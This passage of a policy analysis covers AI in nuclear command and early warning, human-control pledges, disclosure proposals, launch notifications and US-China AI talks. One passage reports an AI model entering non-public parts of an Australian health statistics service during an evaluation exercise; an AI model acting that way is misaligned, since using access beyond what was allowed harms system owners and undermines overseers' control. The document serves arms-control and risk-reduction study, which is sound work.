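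Pakistan made the broader promise when it endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, but it has very little time for human decisions when a missile is incoming. An adviser to its prime minister said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a political interest in stressing the danger, but even several times as long would have left little time to deliberate. Su and colleagues see such short warning times as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI.

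Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot make a promise of this kind. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

| Statement | Sensor and analysis | Options | Decision | Transmission |
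|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policy, June 2022 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| French, British and US working paper, July 2022; REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | "Critical" actions | "Critical" actions | Yes | "Critical" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "Critical" actions | "Critical" actions | Yes | "Critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
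| Karakaev, December 2024 | No | No | For now | No |
| Xi, September and November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Bessent on the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | By implication | Unclear |

North Korea's law also illustrates a gap in every row of the table, because a human can make a decision long before anyone carries it out. Each new British prime minister writes letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who would open them only if an attack had destroyed the government. The prime minister therefore decides without knowing the circumstances, perhaps years in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. According to people who worked on it, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, the system would pass launch authority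 to officers in a bunker.

People still act at the end of both procedures. But a leader could approve a rule in peacetime, leave a machine to apply it, and then claim that a human had decided. A promise that a person must act after the attack has begun would rule this out. The American defence act, which requires positive human actions, comes closest to such a promise.

### Keeping the promise while depending on AI

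If a state promises only that a human will decide on nuclear use, it can keep that promise and still start a nuclear war because of a machine's error. Suppose its early-warning model, which merges satellite and radar data, falsely reports 40 incoming missiles, and another program recommends a strike on the enemy's silos. The president has eight minutes to decide, sees no reason to doubt the report, and approves the launch.

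What the president contributes in such a case depends on what the president knew beforehand, and some simple arithmetic shows how much. Let *p* be the chance, before the alarm, that an attack is under way, *d* the chance that the system reports a real attack, and *f* the chance that it reports an attack when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In an illustration with invented numbers, a very good warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 99% chance of being real.

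A person in the decision step is therefore valuable mainly for knowing things that the detector doesn't. Petrov used such knowledge in 1983 when he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. But if AI also writes the intelligence summaries that a president reads in the weeks before the alarm, *p* comes from software too. If those summaries wrongly describe preparations for war, they could lead the president to believe a false alarm that someone who hadn't relied on them would have doubted.

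Jack Shanahan is a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre. His central argument in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) is that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true" but has no authority over the weapons. Much of that AI would be in conventional intelligence and command systems, which most promises about nuclear use do not clearly cover.

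This dependence has probably begun. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data, as quoted by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark does not show that AI judges whether the United States is under attack, since the command has other duties, and it is consistent with the promise to keep a human in the loop.

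Leaders have relied on machines for warning since the invention of radar, and a promise not to do so would rule out early warning altogether. The Soviet system that failed in 1983 did not use machine learning, and investigators could trace its mistake to sunlight reflecting off clouds. But engineers may struggle to explain a trained model's error even afterwards, and a duty officer has almost no chance of doing so within eight minutes.

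### Objections to the statements

Nuclear policy researchers Saltini and Pan, cited by Su and colleagues, argued in 2024 that without benchmarks, commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". For example, the phrase "human control" is too vague to determine whether an officer with 90 seconds and one screen is in control. A benchmark might set a minimum time for deliberation, or a maximum yearly chance that the warning system falsely reports an attack.

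Defenders can answer that governments usually agree on a principle before they agree on numbers, and that the promise at least excludes fully automated launch. Shanahan calls the Lima sentence "an important starting point". That is fair, but few governments seem to want fully automated launch anyway. The illusion becomes dangerous when legislators or the public mistake a promise about the last human step for a promise about the whole chain. It also remains open whether a rival has reason to believe even the narrow promise.

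Governments without nuclear weapons have raised a different objection. In February 2023 the United States circulated a draft Political Declaration on military AI that included the 2022 sentence on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, but the sentence was absent from the version it opened for endorsement that November. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins explained that consultations had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had questioned the principle, and some privately feared that it would legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

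The fear makes sense because the phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where human control is supposed to help keep an attack lawful and someone accountable for it. Applying the phrase to nuclear weapons can imply that a launch is acceptable if the right person approves it. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with the laws of war.

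However, a government can support a rule against automated launch without endorsing nuclear war, just as it can support a hotline between nuclear powers. More than 60 countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, accepted the disputed sentence in the REAIM Blueprint a year later. Drafters could also address the concern by pairing the sentence with the P5's joint statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Dropping the sentence from the Political Declaration did not make nuclear weapons less legitimate, and it left the declaration with nothing on the most dangerous use of military AI.

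Some nuclear-armed states may have their own reason not to make such a statement. A small nuclear power may fear a decapitation strike, an attack that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. Promising that a living leader must approve every launch would give an enemy one more reason to target that leader. The state could instead delegate the decision to surviving officers, as Britain in effect does, and still leave the decision to humans. Automation is therefore not the only way to deter such a strike, though delegation raises the risk that an officer launches without good cause.

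### Proposals for making human control operational

By 2026 much of the expert debate had moved from whether humans should decide on nuclear use to what they need in order to decide well. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states have to turn the broad principle that humans decide into "operational safeguards". Shanahan had hoped that Trump and Xi would start doing this in September, but the published accounts of their two autumn meetings contain no such safeguards.

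Shanahan separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. The distinction is useful because a safeguard for one may not protect the other. For example, a rule that only the president can order a launch protects the president's authority, but it does not help if someone has corrupted the data on the president's screen.

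Kimball is concerned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of decisions. Staff prepare nuclear targets and options long before a crisis. If software proposes them and busy officers approve them with little scrutiny, a president may later choose freely among options that nobody examined properly. Safeguards would therefore have to apply in peacetime, when planners have time to follow them.

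Su and colleagues had already offered a more detailed menu in 2025:

- nuclear-armed states could tell one another which features of AI they find destabilising, and at which steps of command and control;
- each could adopt strict standards for testing AI in nuclear systems and review them regularly;
- each could include AI failures in a fail-safe review, an internal search for ways that nuclear systems might go wrong;
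- engineers could build in a way to shut down a system that misbehaves;
- states could jointly ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems, including on platforms that carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

The fail-safe review is the easiest to adopt, because a government can do it alone, keep the findings secret and still announce that it looked at AI. The shutdown mechanism would require a simpler backup system, because an army that switches off its early-warning software in a crisis may leave its leaders unable to see an attack coming. The ban resembles the one CNAS proposed for uncrewed platforms, but including dual-use platforms could extend it to many drones that their owners regard as conventional.

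The UN debate on autonomous weapons could supply some of the missing benchmarks. A 2024 report by the secretary-general lists what states think an operator needs, including sufficient information about the system, the ability to change its task and the ability to interrupt it. In nuclear command, this would mean that a leader should know how often the warning software has been wrong, be able to ask for other options, and be able to stop an order at any point before launch.

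A state could also promise never to launch on a warning based on AI alone. Under such a promise, officers in the example of the 40 missiles would have had to tell the president whether a separate system, or people reading the raw signals, had confirmed the attack. The American practice of requiring two kinds of sensor would satisfy the promise only if different software, or different people, interpreted each one. If a single model merges the satellite and radar data, one mistake can make both sensors seem to agree.

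## Nuclear measures: disclosing AI in modernisation plans and early warning

Even if a government promises that humans will decide on nuclear use, its rivals still do not know which of its nuclear systems rely on AI. To address this, Boulanin and colleagues propose in their remaining nuclear measures that states disclose the use of AI in their modernisation plans and early warning, and give advance notice of harmless activities.

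### Where AI could enter

The United States and the Soviet Union built rule-based AI into their nuclear command systems during the Cold War, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh's background paper for SIPRI (2024). Early-warning systems still use it to detect launches and calculate missile paths before human operators validate the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls such systems semi-automated and expects newer AI to improve how they process, verify and present information. A government could therefore truthfully say that its early warning uses AI even if the software were 40 years old. A useful disclosure would specify whether the software uses machine learning.

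| Use | What machine learning could do | What a rival would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tell missile launches from fires and sunlight; merge satellite and radar data | A false alarm that leads to a launch |
| Decision support | Summarise a crisis, predict the enemy's next move, rank responses | Leaders misled or hurried into a strike |
| Targeting | Find mobile launchers and submarines; update target lists quickly | Losing its ability to retaliate |
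| Delivery systems | Steer missiles past defences; navigate uncrewed vehicles | Weapons that nobody can recall or stop |
| Stockpile maintenance | Predict which parts will fail; speed up warhead production | A larger or longer-lasting arsenal |

Apart from automated launch, AI used for targeting would probably alarm a rival most, because it is dangerous to the rival when it works as intended. AI used for early warning is mainly dangerous when it fails. Disclosing evidence that software rarely makes mistakes should therefore reassure a rival if the software is used for early warning, but would frighten the rival if it is used to track submarines.

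The most alarming uses of AI may not appear in a nuclear modernisation plan. SIPRI describes plans by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to spend heavily on labelling satellite images so that machine learning can analyse them better. Such analysis could help locate missile silos and mobile launchers, but the agency serves the whole government and does not run nuclear forces.

Governments also disagree on what counts as part of the nuclear system. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and force management. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon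 is replacing. If both governments declared that they had no machine learning in NC3, the American statement would cover far more equipment. A disclosure should therefore list the systems it covers.

### What the nine states have disclosed

In February 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government who was working on integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and whether it had commissioned research on high-risk uses. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the minister Lord Coaker replied that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use and that Britain does not discuss detailed command and control matters. He added that research to understand and reduce the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, and repeated Britain's promise of human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

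The answer confirms that Britain is studying the risks but does not reveal whether its nuclear forces use AI. Later answers added little. When an MP asked in May 2025 whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or policy, the UK Ministry of Defence replied with general statements about safe and responsible AI. In March 2026, asked about safeguards on the missile submarines, the ministry promised in *Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that humans would keep control "regardless of any potential application" of AI. When a government says this little, analysts tend to read too much into each phrase. A foreign analyst could take the change from "use" to "potential application" as a hint that Britain has not yet installed any AI, but it may equally be an official's choice of words.

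An older British disclosure is probably more reassuring. Britain has said since 1998 that its patrolling missile submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. If that is still true, officials would have days to discover a mistake in the warning software, whether or not it used AI.

American officials have been more open about their aims than about particular systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. By March 2026 the command was describing AI as integral to its data analysis. Scharre and Depp (2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*) gave a more modest account to the defence website War on the Rocks, saying that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continued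 in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The two accounts are compatible, because a nuclear command can depend on AI for intelligence without putting it into the launch process.

The most detailed public account of who oversees American early warning is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which contains written answers from the 2025 nominee to lead Strategic Command. Under the arrangement it describes, Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that merges their data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the early-warning system as a whole. Correll promised rigorous oversight of certification and "comprehensive end-to-end testing". He also supported adding non-traditional sensors to draw on real-time data from more sources.

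A rival can learn from these answers who is responsible and that somebody tests the system from end to end. Correll did not mention AI in his answers on warning or NC3, but a Russian or Chinese analyst may well conclude that Strategic Command intends to use machine learning, because merging data from many unfamiliar sensors is an obvious use for it.

The table separates what governments have said from what outsiders have inferred. It leaves out statements that only promise human control.

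| State | Official statements on AI in nuclear forces | Outside inference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strategic Command relies on AI to analyse data; the warhead agency uses it in modernisation | Work on NC3 cybersecurity; AI in B-52 maintenance |
| Russia | The Strategic Rocket Forces are introducing AI for routine tasks; Poseidon is an uncrewed nuclear torpedo | An AI control function for the S-500 air-defence system |
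| China | A 2015 strategy promised better early warning and command, without mentioning AI | AI in DF-26 missile guidance; research on merging warning data |
| France | None known that describes specific nuclear uses | The navy's AI for analysing underwater sound could help protect missile submarines |
| United Kingdom | Research on the risks of AI in sensitive uses is under way | Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States, so American upgrades could reach it |
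| India | None known | AI in Agni missile production; deep learning for radar; plans for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites |
| Pakistan | None known | Very short warning times create an incentive to use AI |
| Israel | None, since it does not confirm having nuclear weapons | Little beyond its use of AI in conventional war |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for automatic retaliation, without mentioning AI | Little public evidence |

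The American entry on warheads comes from Senate testimony in October 2025 by David Beck, then the nominee to run defence programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Hardly anyone noticed the testimony until The Washington Times (2025) reported it. This shows that some disclosures reach foreign governments only if their analysts read the records of legislative hearings.

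Outsiders' inferences vary in strength. An engineer's article about deep learning for radar shows that someone has studied the idea, but not that the armed forces have adopted it. Even McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), writing for the US State Department in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, said only that the United States, Russia and China were likely to explore nuclear uses of AI.

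In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found little detailed official information on how nuclear-armed states saw the role of AI in their nuclear forces or modernisation plans. In 2024 SIPRI still called such information "severely limited". This remains largely true in December 2026. American and Russian officials now acknowledge that organisations running nuclear weapons use AI, and Britain acknowledges that it is researching the risks. But no nuclear-armed state appears to have published an account of which parts of its modernisation plan involve machine learning, or how its officers supervise machine learning in early warning.

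### Fail-safe reviews

A government that will not describe its systems can still announce that it has conducted a fail-safe review, which searches them for faults. The United States held its first such review under President George H.W. Bush. The panel, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, reported in 1992 and authorised more than 50 steps (Andreasen, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, 2024). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) is based on a redacted version because much of the report remains classified. The passage on reducing risks with China, for example, is entirely blacked out.

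One safeguard the panel studied did become public: coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, which prevent a submarine crew from launching without a code from outside the submarine. The Pentagon referred to its plans for the locks in documents from 1994 and 1995, and NTI finds that it finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. A foreign government could thus learn that the locks made it much harder for an American submarine crew to start a war by itself, without learning how to defeat them. Disclosures about AI could likewise announce that a safeguard exists and what it prevents, while keeping its design secret.

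Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022), it was to cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for attack warning and assessment, so AI in early warning fell within its scope. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a version, so rivals do not know whether the reviewers looked at machine learning or what they found.

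Even a two-page summary would help. It could list the kinds of system the reviewers examined, whether they tested for AI failures, and how many recommendations the Pentagon accepted. For its headings, the summary could use the standard framework proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The framework's hazards include officers trusting software too readily, models generating false information, and flaws that hackers could exploit. The Pentagon could publish the list of hazards it checks without releasing the results.

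### A sample disclosure

The following page is an example of what a state might publish. Arvenia is an imaginary state with warning satellites, radars, land-based missiles and a few missile submarines. Most of the safeguards come from the technical and organisational measures that Boulanin and colleagues recommend.

*Artificial intelligence in the nuclear forces of Arvenia: a statement by the Ministry of Defence*

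1. Arvenia is replacing its early-warning network and will finish by 2034. The new network uses machine learning to tell missile launches from other sources of heat and to remove clutter from radar signals.
2. Arvenia uses machine learning to plan the maintenance of its missiles and submarines.
3. Arvenia does not use machine learning to choose nuclear targets, recommend a nuclear response or transmit a launch order. It will announce any change to this policy a year in advance.
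4. Trained officers assess every warning and can see the original sensor data. The warning network has no connection through which it could launch a weapon.
5. Officers do not report an attack as confirmed until both satellites and radars have detected it. Different software, trained on different data, interprets each.
6. Testers who are independent of the developers approve each new version of the warning software. It then runs beside the old version for six months before officers rely on it.
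7. Officers practise every month with simulated false alarms and with simulated attacks that the software misses.
8. Last year two false warnings reached a senior officer, and neither reached the prime minister. Arvenia will publish these figures every year.

The next table shows what each line of the page, if believed, would mean to a rival planning to attack Arvenia and to a rival that fears an attack by Arvenia. These may be the same government, since a state that fears an attack usually also plans for one.

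| Line | What it reveals to a rival planning an attack | How it reassures a rival fearing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modernisation | Old and new equipment must work together until 2034; decoys designed to fool a trained model might work | The AI in the new network is for detecting attacks |
| 2. Maintenance | The maintenance software may be worth hacking | Very little, since few rivals worry about this use |
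| 3. Uses ruled out | Retaliation depends on people, who need time and whom an attack could kill | Software will not pick nuclear targets or urge a launch, and a change of policy will not come as a surprise |
| 4. Officers and separation | Hacking the warning network cannot launch a missile, so an attacker would do better to confuse the officers | A software error cannot start a war unless people act on it |
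| 5. Two kinds of sensor | Blinding either the satellites or the radars could delay confirmation | One faulty sensor or model cannot produce a confirmed attack |
| 6. Testing | A trick that fools the current software may keep working for at least six months | Nobody can rush an untested update into service |
| 7. Training | Almost nothing | Officers have practice in doubting the software |
| 8. False warnings | A rough idea of how sensitive the system is | A figure to follow from year to year |

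The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack is the most reassuring line and the most dangerous to publish. Suppose satellites and radars each detect 99% of attacks and each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms to one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. It also doubles the share of attacks that go unconfirmed, from 1% to about 2%. Much of the reassurance depends on the promise of separate software, because if one flawed model interpreted both sets of data, its mistakes could produce a confirmed false alarm as often as one day in 1,000.

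But an attacker that destroyed the radars first would prevent confirmation. Arvenia would need an exception for the loss of a sensor, and it would have good reason to keep the details secret. It could add a sentence saying only that other procedures apply if the satellites or radars stop working. This would discourage an attacker from disabling them, but a frightened rival would wonder what Arvenia might do if a radar simply broke down during a crisis.

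The line on ruled-out uses has a different weakness, because it covers nuclear targets but not conventional forces. Arvenia's navy could use machine learning to follow a rival's missile submarines without breaking the promise. A rival that fears losing its second-strike capability would gain more from a sentence ruling this out than from the rest of the page. However, a state already doing this could not honestly rule it out, and other states may want to keep the option.

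Publishing a count of false warnings would embarrass a government, but the United States has disclosed such failures before. In November 1979 a simulated attack got into the live American warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alerts. Two senators investigated, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) issued their report in classified and unclassified versions. An attacker could try to learn from such figures by staging suspicious launches and seeing whether the number rose, but an annual total without dates would make this difficult. If a government stays silent, the press may also report its errors first. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a September 2026 CNN report about false intelligence that AI had given the US military during the war with Iran.

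Lines that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, an idea known as the mosaic theory. US Strategic Command applied it in 2020 when it released an instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems and their command and control. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command withheld even some unclassified passages because, combined, they would have revealed classified relationships. An attacker could combine lines 1, 5 and 6 of the Arvenian page into a rough plan to strike before 2034, blind the radars, and use a deception that the Arvenians have had no time to correct.

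Arvenia could prevent most of this by deleting the year 2034 and the six-month trial period. A frightened rival gains little from either number, because it mainly wants to know who checks the software, what the software cannot do, and whether one mistake could lead to a launch. The page would still answer those questions and reveal more than any nuclear-armed state has published on the subject.

### How missile-launch notification works

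The last nuclear measure is advance notice of harmless activity, which has worked for missile tests for decades. A test missile can look like an attack in its first minutes of flight. If the other side's officers know when and where to expect it, they can compare the radar track with the notice instead of guessing.

A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The two sides exchange notices through dedicated offices in their capitals, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each notice remains valid for four days to allow for bad weather and technical delays. For a launch from a submarine, the notice needs to name only the sea or the quarter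 of the ocean, which gives radar operators the information they need without helping anyone find the submarine.

India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005. Each country gives at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it will test a ballistic missile from land or sea. The agreement also keeps launch sites at least 40 kilometres, and impact areas at least 75 kilometres, from the border and the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but Pakistan also had no regular notices of cruise missile launches to compare it with.

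China and Russia signed their agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for another ten years. It covers space rockets as well as ballistic missiles, which is sensible because a satellite launch can also look like an attack.

According to NTI, the American fail-safe panel recommended in 1992 that Washington and Moscow go further by developing a shared lexicon of command-and-control terms and joint initiatives to provide timely launch warning. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both sides would exchange warning data, but it never opened. Such a centre could be more useful now, because officers who doubted their own software could check its report against data from the other country's sensors, provided they trusted that country not to lie.

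### What an AI version would have to specify

A missile launch is easy to put in an agreement because it happens at one time and place, and satellites can see it. Most military uses of AI have no such moment. A navy can load new software onto a drone without any visible sign, and other countries could not tell whether it had given notice. Notice that a state was switching to new warning software would also tell an attacker when mistakes were most likely. An AI agreement would therefore work best for physical activities that other states can observe, and for exercises that could cause confusion. It would have to settle at least the following points:

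- the activities that require notice, for example any voyage by an uncrewed vessel without constant human control within 100 kilometres of a listed naval base;
- the dates and the area, which should be broad enough to conceal the exact route;
- the number and type of vehicles, whether they carry weapons, and how others can recognise them;
- what a vehicle will do if it loses contact with its operators, such as surface, stop or return home;
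- whom to call, and how quickly the owner must report a lost vehicle.

The last two points have no equivalent in the missile agreements. They would matter in a case like the lost drone near Murmansk, where an earlier notice would have been out of date as soon as the drone strayed from its area.

There is also a precedent for giving notice of military exercises. In 1989 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year. A similar agreement for AI would have to cover exercises run largely on computers. If Arvenia fed simulated attacks into its warning software, officers who mistook them for real ones might put missiles on alert, as American officers began to do in 1979. A rival notified of the exercise would have a harmless explanation for the alert. The notice would need to include only when the exercise starts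 and ends and which visible movements of forces belong to it, not a description of the simulated attack.

Seabed surveys are harder, because the proposal by Boulanin and colleagues applies to exploration "for peaceful purposes", and nobody can verify a purpose from a distance. A map made to route an internet cable also helps a navy predict how sound travels through the water, and therefore where submarines could hide. The notice would be more useful if it concentrated on details others can check, such as the area, the dates and the vehicles. A coastal state could then see whether the survey kept to its plan and draw its own conclusions about the purpose.

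The nuclear-armed states test few long-range missiles in a year, but a large navy may soon operate hundreds of uncrewed vessels. If it announced every voyage, the officials who receive the notices would stop reading them. Requiring notices only for voyages near a short list of sensitive places, such as the waters around submarine bases and the straits that submarines have to cross, would keep the number manageable. However, each government would have to help draw up the list and might hesitate to tell rivals which waters it considers most sensitive. It could reveal less by listing only bases that are already public knowledge.

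Notices also have to reach the crews who monitor early-warning systems. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before officers established that the rocket was flying away from Russia. An AI agreement should therefore require each government to pass notices to its warning centres and naval headquarters, and to test regularly that they arrive. If machine learning helps to interpret the sensor data, the duty officers should receive the notice separately from the software's assessment, so that they can use one to check the other.

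## Unilateral, bilateral, trilateral and multilateral routes

A government can announce a rule about its own nuclear AI without another state's agreement. A scheme for exchanging notices needs at least one partner, and a treaty usually also needs approval from the partner's parliament. Boulanin and colleagues judged unilateral steps to be quick but uneven and easy to reverse, and treaties to carry more weight but take longer. They placed agreed confidence-building measures between the two.

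Comparing these routes involves both how many governments take part and how firmly they commit themselves. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was binding on its two parties, whereas the REAIM Blueprint, endorsed by more than 60 governments, is non-binding. The number of participants matters because every pair of states has its own disputes. Two states have one relationship to manage, three have three, the P5 have ten, and all nine nuclear-armed states have 36.

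| Route | Example | Time to agree | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral order | Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, October 2024 | One signature | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Bilateral CBM | US-Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Ready for signature at a summit | Survived the end of the Soviet Union |
| Bilateral treaty | New START, 2010 | About a year of talks, then ten months to enter into force | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |
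| Multilateral declaration | REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Drafted for a single summit | The United States did not sign its successor |
| Multilateral treaty | UN talks on autonomous weapons, since 2014 | No treaty yet | The talks continue |

The launch agreement has the best record of the five. When Russia suspended New START, it stopped the treaty's data exchanges but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. A launch notice requires little of the sender and also protects it. A CBM that required more, such as an account of the software in an early-warning network, might not have lasted as well.

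Unilateral steps vary more in durability than the SIPRI comparison suggests. Trump could cancel Biden's memorandum by himself, but he would need Congress to change the passage on positive human actions in the defence act of December 2024. Britain's 2022 promise of human political control has survived a change of governing party. The criticism that unilateral steps are uneven is better founded, because four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made no comparable promise. A government that discloses information unilaterally also loses the chance to trade it.

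### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on the technology. Neither side announced a result, and no second round followed. That July, China suspended separate talks on arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear use came in November, two months before Biden left office.

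The subject came up again in the trade talks in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, and quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", and expected to handle the follow-up through the same mechanism. By contrast, diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting.

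Both governments announced an agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints their texts together. The two match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials negotiated one text and each side then adjusted it.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
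| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. If an official in Beijing understood "SI incidents" as researchers would, the channel would cover only systems far more capable than people, which would exclude a faulty drone. The Chinese wording is broader and better for avoiding accidents.

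The two governments also wanted somewhat different things from the agreement. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supported dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, in its "AI+" Opinions, favours the United Nations as the main forum. A bilateral channel is compatible with both positions, which probably helped make the agreement possible.

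### What happened in November

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list the work on testing or human judgment. A week after the speech, neither government had announced a date for a separate session.

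Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

Whether the promised exchange took place therefore depends on what counts as one. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington can reasonably say the two countries kept to their timetable. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced a "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of officials with an agenda. By early December neither government appears to have announced such a meeting, published anything on testing, or said the channel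 was open.

Export controls make the next steps harder. Three days before the summit, according to BigGo Finance, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test relations. The curbs also give China a reason to be careful about what it reports. If China candidly reported that a Chinese model had broken into foreign networks, Washington would learn how capable the model was, and American officials could cite the report to argue for tighter controls.

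### What an alert would have to settle

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is the usual comparison for the new channel, but it was meant for events its users could recognise with little trouble, such as a nuclear explosion or a missile launch. AI incidents range from a chatbot's error to an attack on a power grid. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

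In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Much is undecided about how a similar incident would be handled if the server belonged to a Chinese ministry.

The governments would first need a threshold for reporting. The intrusion caused little known damage, so an American official might consider it too minor to report. A Chinese official who found an American program inside a government network would probably disagree. A threshold based on damage would exclude this case. One based on unauthorised entry to a government system would include it and be more useful, because the victim often discovers the entry long before anyone can measure the damage.

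Lonergan observes that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore want to report an American model for spreading political material in Chinese, which Washington would regard as free speech. The two governments could avoid this dispute by limiting the first version of the channel to software that acts on computers or machines in the other country without permission.

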